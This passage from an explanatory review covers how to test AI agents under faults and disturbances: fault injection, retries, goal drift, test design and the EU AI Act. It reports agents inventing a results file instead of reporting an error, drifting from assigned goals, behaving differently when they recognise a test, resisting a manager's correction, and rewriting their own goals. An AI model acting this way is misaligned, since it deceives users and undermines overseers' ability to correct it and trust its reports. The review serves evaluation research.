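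*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) builds on evidence that networks without nonlinear units don't lose plasticity. Such networks can learn only simple relationships, so the goal is a design that keeps some of their resistance to plasticity loss but can also learn more complex relationships.

The size of the problem depends partly on how the tester changes the task. Most experiments switch tasks abruptly, but *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that gradual changes greatly reduce the loss of plasticity. A robot moved to a new building faces an abrupt change, while the language people use changes slowly. Abrupt change can't be the only cause, though, because Dohare and colleagues' robot failed on a floor that never changed.

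Dohare and colleagues thought a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports one on smaller models of the same general design, with 5 million to 314 million weights. The researchers trained the models on a series of languages and measured how well they could then learn Vietnamese, which was not in the series. Models of every size eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, even when the mix of training languages stayed constant. Larger models lasted longer, but their endurance grew more slowly than their size. The largest current models are far bigger than any in the study, so it is uncertain whether the trend extends to them.

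Ordinary fine-tuning probably doesn't last long enough to make later tasks much harder to learn. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights on three tasks in turn, with 20 passes through the data for each, and found that the later tasks became only slightly harder to learn.

### Recovering a behaviour and learning a new one

Training history can speed up relearning and slow down new learning. Huang and colleagues' models returned more quickly to a previously learned behaviour, while Dohare and colleagues' networks became worse at tasks they had never seen. A tester who only switches a model back and forth between two behaviours could therefore see it recover faster each time and conclude that it was becoming more adaptable, while its ability to learn anything else declined.

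Suppose a model takes 200 examples to recover a behaviour in the first cycle and 100 in the tenth. The tester can save a copy after each cycle and train it on an unfamiliar task. If the same copy will then go through further cycles, each test needs a different task of similar difficulty. If a fresh model needs 500 examples to learn the task and the copy from the tenth cycle needs 900, the model can still recover the old behaviour easily but has lost some of its capacity to adapt. The final score on the new task also matters, because a network with many dormant units may never reach the fresh model's level.

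## Injecting faults into the tools and surroundings of AI agents

Fine-tuning disturbs the model itself, but an agent can also fail while its model is unchanged, such as when a search tool stops responding or a database returns yesterday's stock levels. Testers now cause such faults on purpose, using a method that software engineers developed for large online services.

### Chaos engineering

Chaos engineering is the practice of causing failures in running software to find out whether the system as a whole keeps working. A test has four steps:

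1. Choose a measure of normal output, such as the number of orders an online shop completes per minute.
2. Predict that this output will stay within a stated range during a particular failure.
3. Cause the failure.
4. Compare the output with what the system produces without the failure.

Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones automatically. Engineers often run these tests on the live service, which, as *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) explains, saves them from building a realistic copy of it. Waiting for faults to occur naturally is a poor substitute because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out, many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous.

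To test an AI agent, engineers usually place a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most calls through but replaces some replies with an error, a delay or false data. Normal output is measured as the share of tasks the agent completes, and the baseline is its result on the same tasks when every call passes through. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends such tests at least monthly, with written criteria for acceptable degradation and recovery time. In a related kind of test, the agent's job is to repair the faults. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes injecting faults into a cluster of computers and scoring how an agent responds.

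### Visible and silent faults

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. They ran each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault. A visible fault returned an error code, while a silent one returned a normal-looking reply with wrong contents, such as a negative stock count. Either could affect a single call or every later call to the same tool. Where several tools could do the same job, the fault affected whichever one the agent tried first, so no agent could avoid it by luck.

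An agent recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when the task had become impossible. These are the average recovery rates of nine models whose instructions warned them that tools might fail:

| Fault | Affects one call | Affects every later call |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks that had no fault, 49% of those with a visible one-call fault and 6% of those with a silent one. With the warning, it completed 76% of the tasks with visible faults and 28% of those with silent ones. The model could evidently detect some bad replies when told to look for them, but seldom did so otherwise. Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only on tasks with faults, so it is uncertain whether it would also make an agent distrust good replies.

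*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 12 types of fault, running each configuration ten times per type. The agents passed about 92% of trials in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of trials in which a tool returned bad data.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) found no such gap. Gupta ran 1,280 trials of agents that scheduled meetings, booked travel, handled support tickets and took shop orders, and compared fault types using 80 trials of each. Agents passed 79 with timeouts, 78 with incomplete replies, 77 with a mixture of faults, and 75 with rate limits, where a service refuses calls that come too quickly. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but they caused only two more failures than the mixture, which could easily be chance. With so few failures, these trials can't show whether visible or silent faults are worse.

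### Faults that pass and faults that stay

A transient fault clears by itself after a short time, so the agent should usually try again. An intermittent fault comes and goes, so the agent may need several attempts. A permanent fault lasts until someone repairs it, so the agent has to use another tool or tell the user that it can't finish. The agent often can't tell from the first error message which kind of fault it is.

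The timing of a fault can matter more than the agent's skill. AgentChaos, a fault-injection package from 2026, includes an intermittent fault that affects each call with probability 0.3 and a burst that affects the first three calls. Suppose an agent gives up after three failed attempts. With the intermittent fault, all three attempts fail only $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the time. With the burst, the agent always fails, although a fourth attempt would have worked. A tester can vary the length of the burst to find how many consecutive failures the agent tolerates, since a single length shows only whether the agent outlasts that burst.

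Random faults can also make scores depend on luck, because an agent that retries everything looks robust if the fault happens to clear before the next call, while an agent that made a sensible attempt gets a low score if the fault happens to persist. *Bench2Robust* (2026) avoids this by setting in advance whether a retry will work, the agent must switch tools, or no option will work.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects to make the faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* realistic. The projects supply tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Of the failures they used, 91% were permanent, 8% intermittent and under 1% transient. The true share of transient faults is probably much higher, since people rarely report a problem that has gone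 away by the next attempt, so Iannillo and colleagues treat the mixture as a stress test.

The experiment used 25 tasks, two models and three agent frameworks, which are programs that pass messages between a model and its tools. Each combination ran three times under each of three conditions, for 1,350 runs in all. A language model scored how well the agents completed the tasks, and injecting faults lowered the average score from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. Some of this loss was probably unavoidable, because an agent can't recover information that only a permanently broken tool could supply.

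In 12% of the runs in the fault condition, the agent encountered no fault, sometimes because it made no tool calls. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for tool use. As with Ashby's water-bath, a good result may only mean that no disturbance occurred. Excluding the runs in which the agent encountered no fault increases the drop in the average score from 60% to 67%.

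### How the error reaches the model

The same error can lead to different behaviour. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open models three types of error: a temporary one that required a retry, one that identified a value to correct, and a refusal of access, after which the model should stop and tell the user. They varied where the error text appeared in the conversation. Their software always gives the same output for the same input, so any difference came from the wording or layout of the conversation.

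When the error stayed in the tool's reply, five of the first six models tested retried after a temporary error at most 37% of the time. When the researchers moved the error into a note in the user's message, the same five almost always responded correctly. But this version also deleted the failed call from the conversation, which had a serious side effect in Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after an unfixable error 95% of the time in the ordinary layout, but 2% of the time when the failed call was deleted. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time.

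They built this last layout into software that detects errors automatically. On ToolMaze tasks with visible faults, the software raised success by 14.2 points in models of 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 points in models of 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, which scores the final state of longer tasks. In a small coding test where a data service refused access, two models reported the problem in all 12 runs with the software on. With it off, they invented a results file in 33% and 50% of runs.

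The low retry rates seem to conflict with Gupta's results, in which agents passed nearly every trial with timeouts. Gupta used commercial models and different frameworks, so either could explain the difference. A tester comparing two models should at least present the errors to both in the same layout.

### Why repeating an action can do harm

So far, retries have only taken extra time, but they can do damage if the tool changes something. Suppose an agent pays a bill and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent pays again, the customer may pay twice, but if it assumes the payment went through, the bill may remain unpaid. If one payment in a hundred succeeds but loses its confirmation, an agent that always retries will make about one double payment per hundred bills.

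The usual protection is to make the action idempotent, which means that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20°C is idempotent, while turning it up by 1° is not. Engineers can make a payment idempotent by giving it a unique number and having the bank ignore any request whose number it has already processed.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much this helps. Xu recorded 96 responses in which models proposed actions such as updating a support ticket, then replayed the proposals while injecting crashes, lost replies and other faults. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. A separate log recorded what actually happened at the target, regardless of what the agent's software had recorded.

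In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, three simpler versions of the software each repeated the action 117 times. The full version, which used unique numbers to prevent duplicates, never did. Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step that checks with the target after a crash whether the action took place. The software still never repeated an action, so it was safe to send a request again, but in all 100 relevant trials it couldn't determine whether its action had happened. With reconciliation on, it always could.

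The full version ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest. It also marked an action as finished only if evidence had been saved, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The trials reused 24 constructed cases, and Xu designed both the software and the target. The results are good evidence of how each safeguard works but not of how often real agents would repeat an action.

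Woo and colleagues' retry advice, "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed", would be dangerous for payments. They recommend limiting it to actions that are safe to repeat. A benchmark that counts every successful retry as a recovery can also favour an agent that pays twice. Xu's method of counting effects at the target avoids this.

### Model size and agent design

Researchers disagree about whether better models recover better. Iannillo and colleagues compared models of 20 and 120 billion weights from the same family. The larger one finished 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller one 95.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. They also compared what share of its fault-free score each model kept. The estimated difference was almost zero, but its 95% interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, on a scale where 1 means keeping the whole score, so the study can't rule out a substantial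 benefit from size. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", therefore overstates the result, which is only that no benefit appeared.

Zhu and colleagues found that larger models were slightly better at recovering from faults. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on fault-free tasks and a 4.9-point increase in recovery. The models came from several developers and differed in more than size, so the exact ratio between the two gains means little.

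AgentChaos puts the emphasis on the design of the agent system. It damages the model's own replies on their way back to the agent software, for example by cutting them to 30% of their length. The project reports how many percentage points four systems lost on HumanEval, a programming test, averaged over many faults:

| Model | EvoMAC | AutoGen | MAD | MapCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 24.2 | 48.6 |
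| GPT-5.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 18.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.9 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 46.5 |
| Seed-1.8 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 46.8 |

The table shows that the systems' ranking changes with the model, although the project's website reports the same order for all four models. MapCoder always comes last, but MAD is third with Claude and first with GPT-5.2 and Seed. MapCoder does badly because it passes work from a planner to a coder to a debugger, so a damaged early reply spoils everything after it.

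These results are compatible with ToolMaze's, because whether the model or the program around it matters more depends on where the fault enters. AgentChaos damages a reply after the model has written it, so a better model can't prevent the damage, and recovery depends largely on the program. In ToolMaze, the model itself has to notice that a stock count is negative.

Gupta also compared ReAct, an agent design that alternates between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion, which also has the model write a review of its failures before trying again. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, and Gupta concludes that the simpler design is more robust. The difference is 13.5 percentage points, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval is about −3 to 31 points.

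### What a recovery costs

Two agents that complete the same number of tasks may do very different amounts of extra work. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compares ten methods of controlling a simulated household robot on 400 tasks, such as finding and moving objects. It uses three measures in addition to the success rate.

The first is recovery cost, the extra work between the moment a run goes off course, $t_d$, and its return to acceptable progress, $t_r$:

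$$C_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r}\frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau_t^*}\,g_t.$$

Here $W$ is the work that would normally remain at $t_d$, $\Delta\tau_t$ is how long step $t$ took, and $\tau_t^*$ is how long such a step normally takes. The factor $g_t$ combines the excess planning, excess movement and lost progress at that step. Suppose 10 units of work remain and the robot needs five steps to recover, each taking twice the normal time with $g_t=3$. The cost is $5\times2\times3/10=3$. ToolMaze has a measure with the same name, but it runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the number of unnecessary tool calls, so the two can't be compared.

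The second measure is sensitivity. If $\ell(z)$ is an instability score for run $z$, and $\rho(z)$ is the same run with a disturbance of size $\|\rho\|$, the sensitivity is the largest value found of

$$\frac{|\ell(\rho(z))-\ell(z)|}{\|\rho\|}.$$

A high value means a small change, such as rewording the instruction, can greatly alter how the robot acts. Because the value is a maximum, adding trials can raise it but not lower it, and one odd run can determine it.

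The third is stress capacity, the highest severity of disturbance, from 0 to 1, at which performance is still acceptable. The calculation expresses each of five quantities, including task progress, recovery cost and safety, as a ratio to its limit, arranged so that a ratio below 1 means the limit is violated. Performance is acceptable if the lowest few ratios average at least 1. If the two lowest are 0.9 and 1.3, their average is 1.1, so the robot passes while violating one limit. For a safety limit, the lowest ratio alone would be a better criterion.

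Five of the ten methods illustrate how the measures differ:

| Method | Success | Recovery cost | Sensitivity | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded equally often, but Reflexion's recovery overhead was 4.8 times as high. CoPAL's runs still took about 10% more simulated steps overall. ReAct had the lowest recovery overhead but a much lower success rate, so low overhead is useful only when the success rate is also high. Reflexion also withstood more stress than ReAct, contrary to what Gupta's conclusion would suggest. Reflection may be worth the overhead on long physical tasks but unnecessary when a simple retry is enough.

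A language model judge rates each run's progress, choice of actions and efficiency, and those ratings are used in the value estimates that determine the instability score. If the judge mistakes a sensible detour for poor progress, the method will look unstable. The same error affects stress capacity, because instability is one of its five components. Recovery cost is the most trustworthy of the three scores because it relies mainly on system logs.

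Improving one measure can worsen another. A change that helped the baseline method keep going under heavy stress raised task completion from 83% to 92%, but it also raised recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6.

### Staying within limits and keeping to a goal

An agent can also go wrong over a long run even when all its tools work. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues have built benchmarks around homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity within limits, as Ashby required of an essential variable. In *BioBlue* (2025), a language model repeatedly chose how much of something to consume, and too much was as bad as too little. Models often managed this at first, then began to consume as much as possible. When they had several quantities to balance, they tended to pursue one and neglect the rest. Some runs succeeded to the end, but models that started to fail usually did not recover. Many of the runs that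 failed would have passed a test of only a few steps.

Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated stock market, then pressured them towards a competing one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the run.

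*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a follow-up in the same market. Newer models mostly resisted the pressure when they started afresh, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued in its direction. In the reasoning experiments, by contrast, a strong model that took over a weak one's disturbed mathematics nearly always reached the right answer. A likely reason is that a wrong step in mathematics conflicts with rules the model knows, while a history of profitable trades looks reasonable unless the model checks it against the original instructions.

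## Designing a test for a learned system and reading its result

Several of the experiments described so far would have been hard to interpret without one extra run. Ashby had to remove the glass fibre to show that the homeostat depended on it, and pilot A's learning became apparent only when the pilot flew the same failure again. A protocol for testing a learned system consists largely of such runs.

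A hypothetical AI agent settles refund requests for an online shop. It looks up each order in a database, applies the shop's refund rules, and keeps notes that it rereads before handling later requests. A tester wants to know how well the agent works when the database starts returning dates with the day and month swapped.

1. Name the protected quantity and its limits. Here it is the share of requests settled correctly, which the tester checks against the shop's payment records instead of the agent's own reports. The tester might accept 85% and stop the run if wrong payments pass a set sum.
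2. Measure normal variation by running the agent several times with no disturbance. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict with all three random seeds. When three pass-or-fail verdicts disagree, two of the three possible pairs differ, so about 14% of verdicts would change between any two undisturbed runs. Average scores were much steadier.
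3. Grade the disturbances, for example by swapping the dates in 5%, 20% and then all of the records. Keep at least one kind of fault that the developers have never seen, such as prices in the wrong currency.
4. Include a sham disturbance. The tester installs the fault-injecting program and switches it on, but it passes every reply through unchanged. If performance falls anyway, the cause is the equipment or the passage of time.
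5. Run one copy with adaptation on and another with it off. For this agent, that means one copy with notes and one without. For a machine that changes its weights as it runs, it means freezing the weights.
6. Record the whole course, including what the agent writes in its notes. Notes could go wrong unnoticed, as an adaptive controller's gains can.
7. Remove the disturbance and test again. If there is time, apply it a second time, since the flight controller that Dobrokhodov and colleagues tested failed only on the second injection.

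The tester should draw the requests for each phase at random, so that no phase gets harder ones, and should fix the limits and the analysis before the first run.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose the copy with notes handles 200 separate requests in each phase. It settles 90% correctly before the fault, 60% during it and 75% after the tester removes it. The fault cost 30 points and 15 came back, so the agent recovered half the loss:

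$$\frac{75-60}{90-60} = 0.5.$$

The remaining deficit is 15 points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{200}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{200}} \approx 0.037,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 22 points. The deficit is very unlikely to be chance, but it could be mild or serious. The "half" is much less certain, because it divides one uncertain difference by another, and its interval runs from about 23% to 73%. With 800 requests per phase, the interval for the deficit would narrow to about 11 to 19 points.

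These intervals assume that each request is independent of the others, which is doubtful for an agent with notes, since one bad note can spoil many requests. If ten copies each handle 20 requests per phase, and the results within a copy have a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(20-1)\rho = 2.9,$$

and the interval widens to about 3 to 27 points. Many copies with a few requests each are therefore better than a few copies with many.

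The other runs can change what the deficit means. Suppose they came out as follows:

| Run | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, with notes | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Fault, without notes | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Sham, with notes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Without notes, the agent did worse during the fault but returned to normal as soon as it ended, so the fault itself did no lasting harm. With notes, the agent probably kept swapping day and month after the dates were correct again because it had written a note telling itself to swap them. The tester can check this by reading the notes. A tester who saw only the first row would report a partial recovery from the fault and might recommend more adaptation, even though adaptation caused the remaining deficit.

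In this test the notes gained the agent 20 successful requests during the fault and lost it 30 afterwards, so they would be worth having only if faults usually lasted longer than their after-effects. The gain is also uncertain, with an interval from just above zero to about 20 points. If the 75% success rate after the fault were an average of 60% in the first hundred requests and 90% in the second, the agent would probably have found the bad note and dropped it. If the sham run had fallen to 85% by the last phase, only 10 of the 15 points lost would be due to the fault.

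### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate of 90% can mean that an agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks, or that it fails any task one time in ten. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in 18 models. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. One is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family need the same skill but differ in names, order or layout.

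The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the figure would be $0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$. The estimate is higher because a model tends to fail on the same few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

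Small differences between models on single tries became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, went from 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind.

Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which is like turning a machine's self-correction up or down. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for full consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images. Self-correction evidently does little when the model has misread the image.

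The researchers kept only questions that at least one of the models used to write the test had answered wrongly, so the 86% is not a failure rate for everyday use. There is also no comparable figure for people, who answered one question from each family, once, and were right 90.8% of the time. They might not get 16 in a row right either. Each question is a single turn, so the exam measures robustness to small changes, not recovery. For someone designing a recovery test, it is mainly useful as a warning about the baseline. When a model varies this much undisturbed, a tester needs to run each task several times before blaming a failure on the disturbance.

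### Proposals to evaluate AI by disturbing it

Some researchers want disturbance to become a standard part of AI evaluation. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) proposes it for tests of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of mental abilities of an educated adult. One recent method for measuring progress towards AGI scores a model once in each of ten areas and averages the results. Reynolds argues that general intelligence is a "homeostatic" cluster, a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them together when conditions change. Reynolds therefore recommends repeating the measurements after delays of a day to a week, with supports such as search tools removed, and with reworded or noisy questions.

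Removing supports makes sense if they could fail in use. Reynolds would go further and score every system with its supports weakened or removed, so a system that drops from 90% to 45% without them would be scored at 45%. That score is reasonable for judging what the model can do alone, but it doesn't show how well the system works for a company that always runs the model with a dependable search tool.

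The case for delays is weaker, because a delay is informative only if the system stores what it learns or someone updates it in the meantime. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning and then 30% on similar problems in a new session 24 hours later. If the model has frozen weights and no memory, waiting a day doesn't change it, so a new session five minutes later would be the same test.

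Reynolds also proposes an index of whether a model keeps its pattern of strengths and weaknesses, $(1+\bar r)/2$, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between its scores with and without the disturbances. If every score halves, the correlation is still perfect, so Reynolds requires testers to report the change in the average score as well. The index can also fall when scores have barely changed. If a model scores between 79 and 81 in every area, chance changes of a point or two can remove most of the correlation. The suggested danger level of 0.3 also looks too low. No correlation at all gives 0.5, so a model would fall below 0.3 only if many of its strengths and weaknesses had changed places.

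The figures in the proposal are illustrative, and Reynolds tested no models. Others can check the proposal's prediction that, among systems with similar ordinary scores, the more stable ones should do better in real use within six months.

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) borrows from the measurement of human traits. To measure a disposition such as agreeing with mistaken users, a tester would pose the same problem many times, varying the wording, the order of the evidence, the emotional tone or the authority the user claims, and see how the answers change. The result is a profile instead of a single score, reported with the model version, tools, settings, date and confidence intervals. The profile also has an expiry date, which is sensible for systems that developers keep updating.

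Testers treat an answer that changes under superficial rewording as a sign of fragility, but it is hard to decide which changes are superficial. If the tester changes a source's label from "official" to "anonymous", a careful reader should become less confident, and a model that ignores the label is stable but wrong. The tester therefore has to write down before the test which changes should alter the answer.

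The third proposal, made by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, draws on Ashby. They call for an "agent cybernetics" in which a fast loop keeps an agent on its current goal and a slow loop revises the goal when the fast loop keeps failing. For a coding agent, the surrounding software would restate the goal every 20 to 50 steps. If the same requirements were still unmet after several checks, the software would reformulate the goal or ask a person.

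They present this as Ashby's ultrastability, but their agent can change its own limits, whereas the homeostat's slow loop changed its connections and left the 45° limit alone. If a thermostat lowers its target to 12° whenever its heater breaks, it will always report success. The design may still be useful, since some goals are mistaken or out of date, but whoever tests such an agent must judge it by limits it can't alter. It is also much safer for the agent to ask a person than to rewrite its goal alone.

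### What can mislead a tester

The protected quantity may be the wrong one, as it was for Battle's spinning robots. If the shop measured refund requests closed without a complaint, an agent that approved everything would score almost perfectly. One remedy is to add a second quantity that this shortcut would make worse, here the money paid out wrongly. Another is to run the test first on a deliberately bad system, such as the agent that approves everything, and change the test if that system passes.

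Developers may also train a system on the test. Reynolds addresses this by announcing the families of disturbances, drawing the particular ones at random, and publishing the random seeds afterwards so that outsiders can check the draw. Developers then can't prepare for known items, but they can still train on a whole family. That may produce real robustness to the family, but it is little evidence of robustness to others. The Go programs learned to resist the attacks they had trained on and then lost to new variations. Testers should therefore keep whole families of disturbances secret as well as particular examples.

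Hidden items also make it possible to detect training to the test, since a model that did far better on public items than on equally hard hidden ones would be suspect. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, the models ranked in nearly the same order on public and hidden tasks, and the average scores differed by 2.7 points.

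A harder problem is a system that recognises the test and behaves differently during it. Machines have done this without any general intelligence. Software in Volkswagen diesel cars, exposed in 2015, detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. A model can recognise a test by any feature that the test cases share and ordinary work lacks, such as unusually tidy records or customers who never make spelling mistakes. It can do this even if it has never met the particular combination of disturbances, so varying them gives less protection than Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin suggest. They argue that there are too many combinations for a model to learn. Ten versions each of six features already give a million.

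A better reply is to make the test resemble ordinary work. The tester can reuse real past requests, copy faults that have actually occurred, and insert them unannounced among normal tasks, provided that someone can reverse any resulting payments. If the agent performs differently in the sham run than in ordinary work, it may be responding to signs of the test. The tester can also openly label some runs as tests and compare them with unlabelled ones. A difference is evidence that the label affects the system's behaviour. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, because it may have recognised the unlabelled runs as tests too.

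### When returning is the wrong result

A test record can look the same whether an agent is resisting harm or resisting correction. Suppose the shop's refund period is 30 days. A customer tells the agent that it is now 60 days, and later the manager tells the agent that it is now 14. An agent that goes back to 30 days after both messages looks highly resilient, but it has ignored the manager's correction. McKenzie and colleagues raised the same worry about models that resist steering.

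The tester can apply both harmful and legitimate changes, matched in strength, and write down the right response to each beforehand. Suppose agent A undoes 90% of harmful changes and 90% of legitimate ones, while agent B undoes 80% and 15%. If the test uses equal numbers of each and counts every undone change as a recovery, A scores 90% and B about 48%. Yet B is the better agent for most purposes, because it is far easier to correct and only slightly easier to mislead. Seeing this requires separate scores for harmful and legitimate changes.

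The comparison is fair only if the agent has some way to tell the pushes apart. If the manager's notice arrives through a channel that customers can't use, the agent can check where it came from. If the notice and customers' messages arrive as plain text in the same inbox, the test mostly measures how well the agent guesses. Activation steering gives the model no sender to check, so a model that resisted harmful steering and accepted helpful steering would have to judge each push by its effects. If developers rely on steering for safety, it might be better for the model not to resist steering, and for other safeguards to control who can apply it.

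The baseline can be faulty too. If the agent was wrongly refusing requests from one region before the test, a full return to baseline would restore that fault. The agent may also settle into a better way of working, which would count as a failure if the tester measured only return to baseline. The tester should therefore compare the agent's behavior at the end of the run with a fixed standard as well as with the baseline.

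### What the law and standards ask

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for biometric identification or as safety components in certain products. *Article 15* requires these systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults within the system or its surroundings. Backup systems are one permitted way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that it learns from its own biased outputs.

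The article does not prescribe a disturbance test or set a pass mark. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the article's provisions as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance, and identify shortcomings in those provisions. The robustness guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, includes a section on systems that continue to learn.

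Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The Act will not apply directly to machinery, which includes many robots, but the Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery rules, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

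The ISO/IEC 24029 standards cover the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from ISO (2021), is an overview. Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which can prove that a network has some property, produce a counterexample, or reach no conclusion. Its four criteria are stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, with no separate criterion for recovery. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which are the closest to the calculations a disturbance test needs. It was still a draft when ISO members finished voting on it in April 2026.
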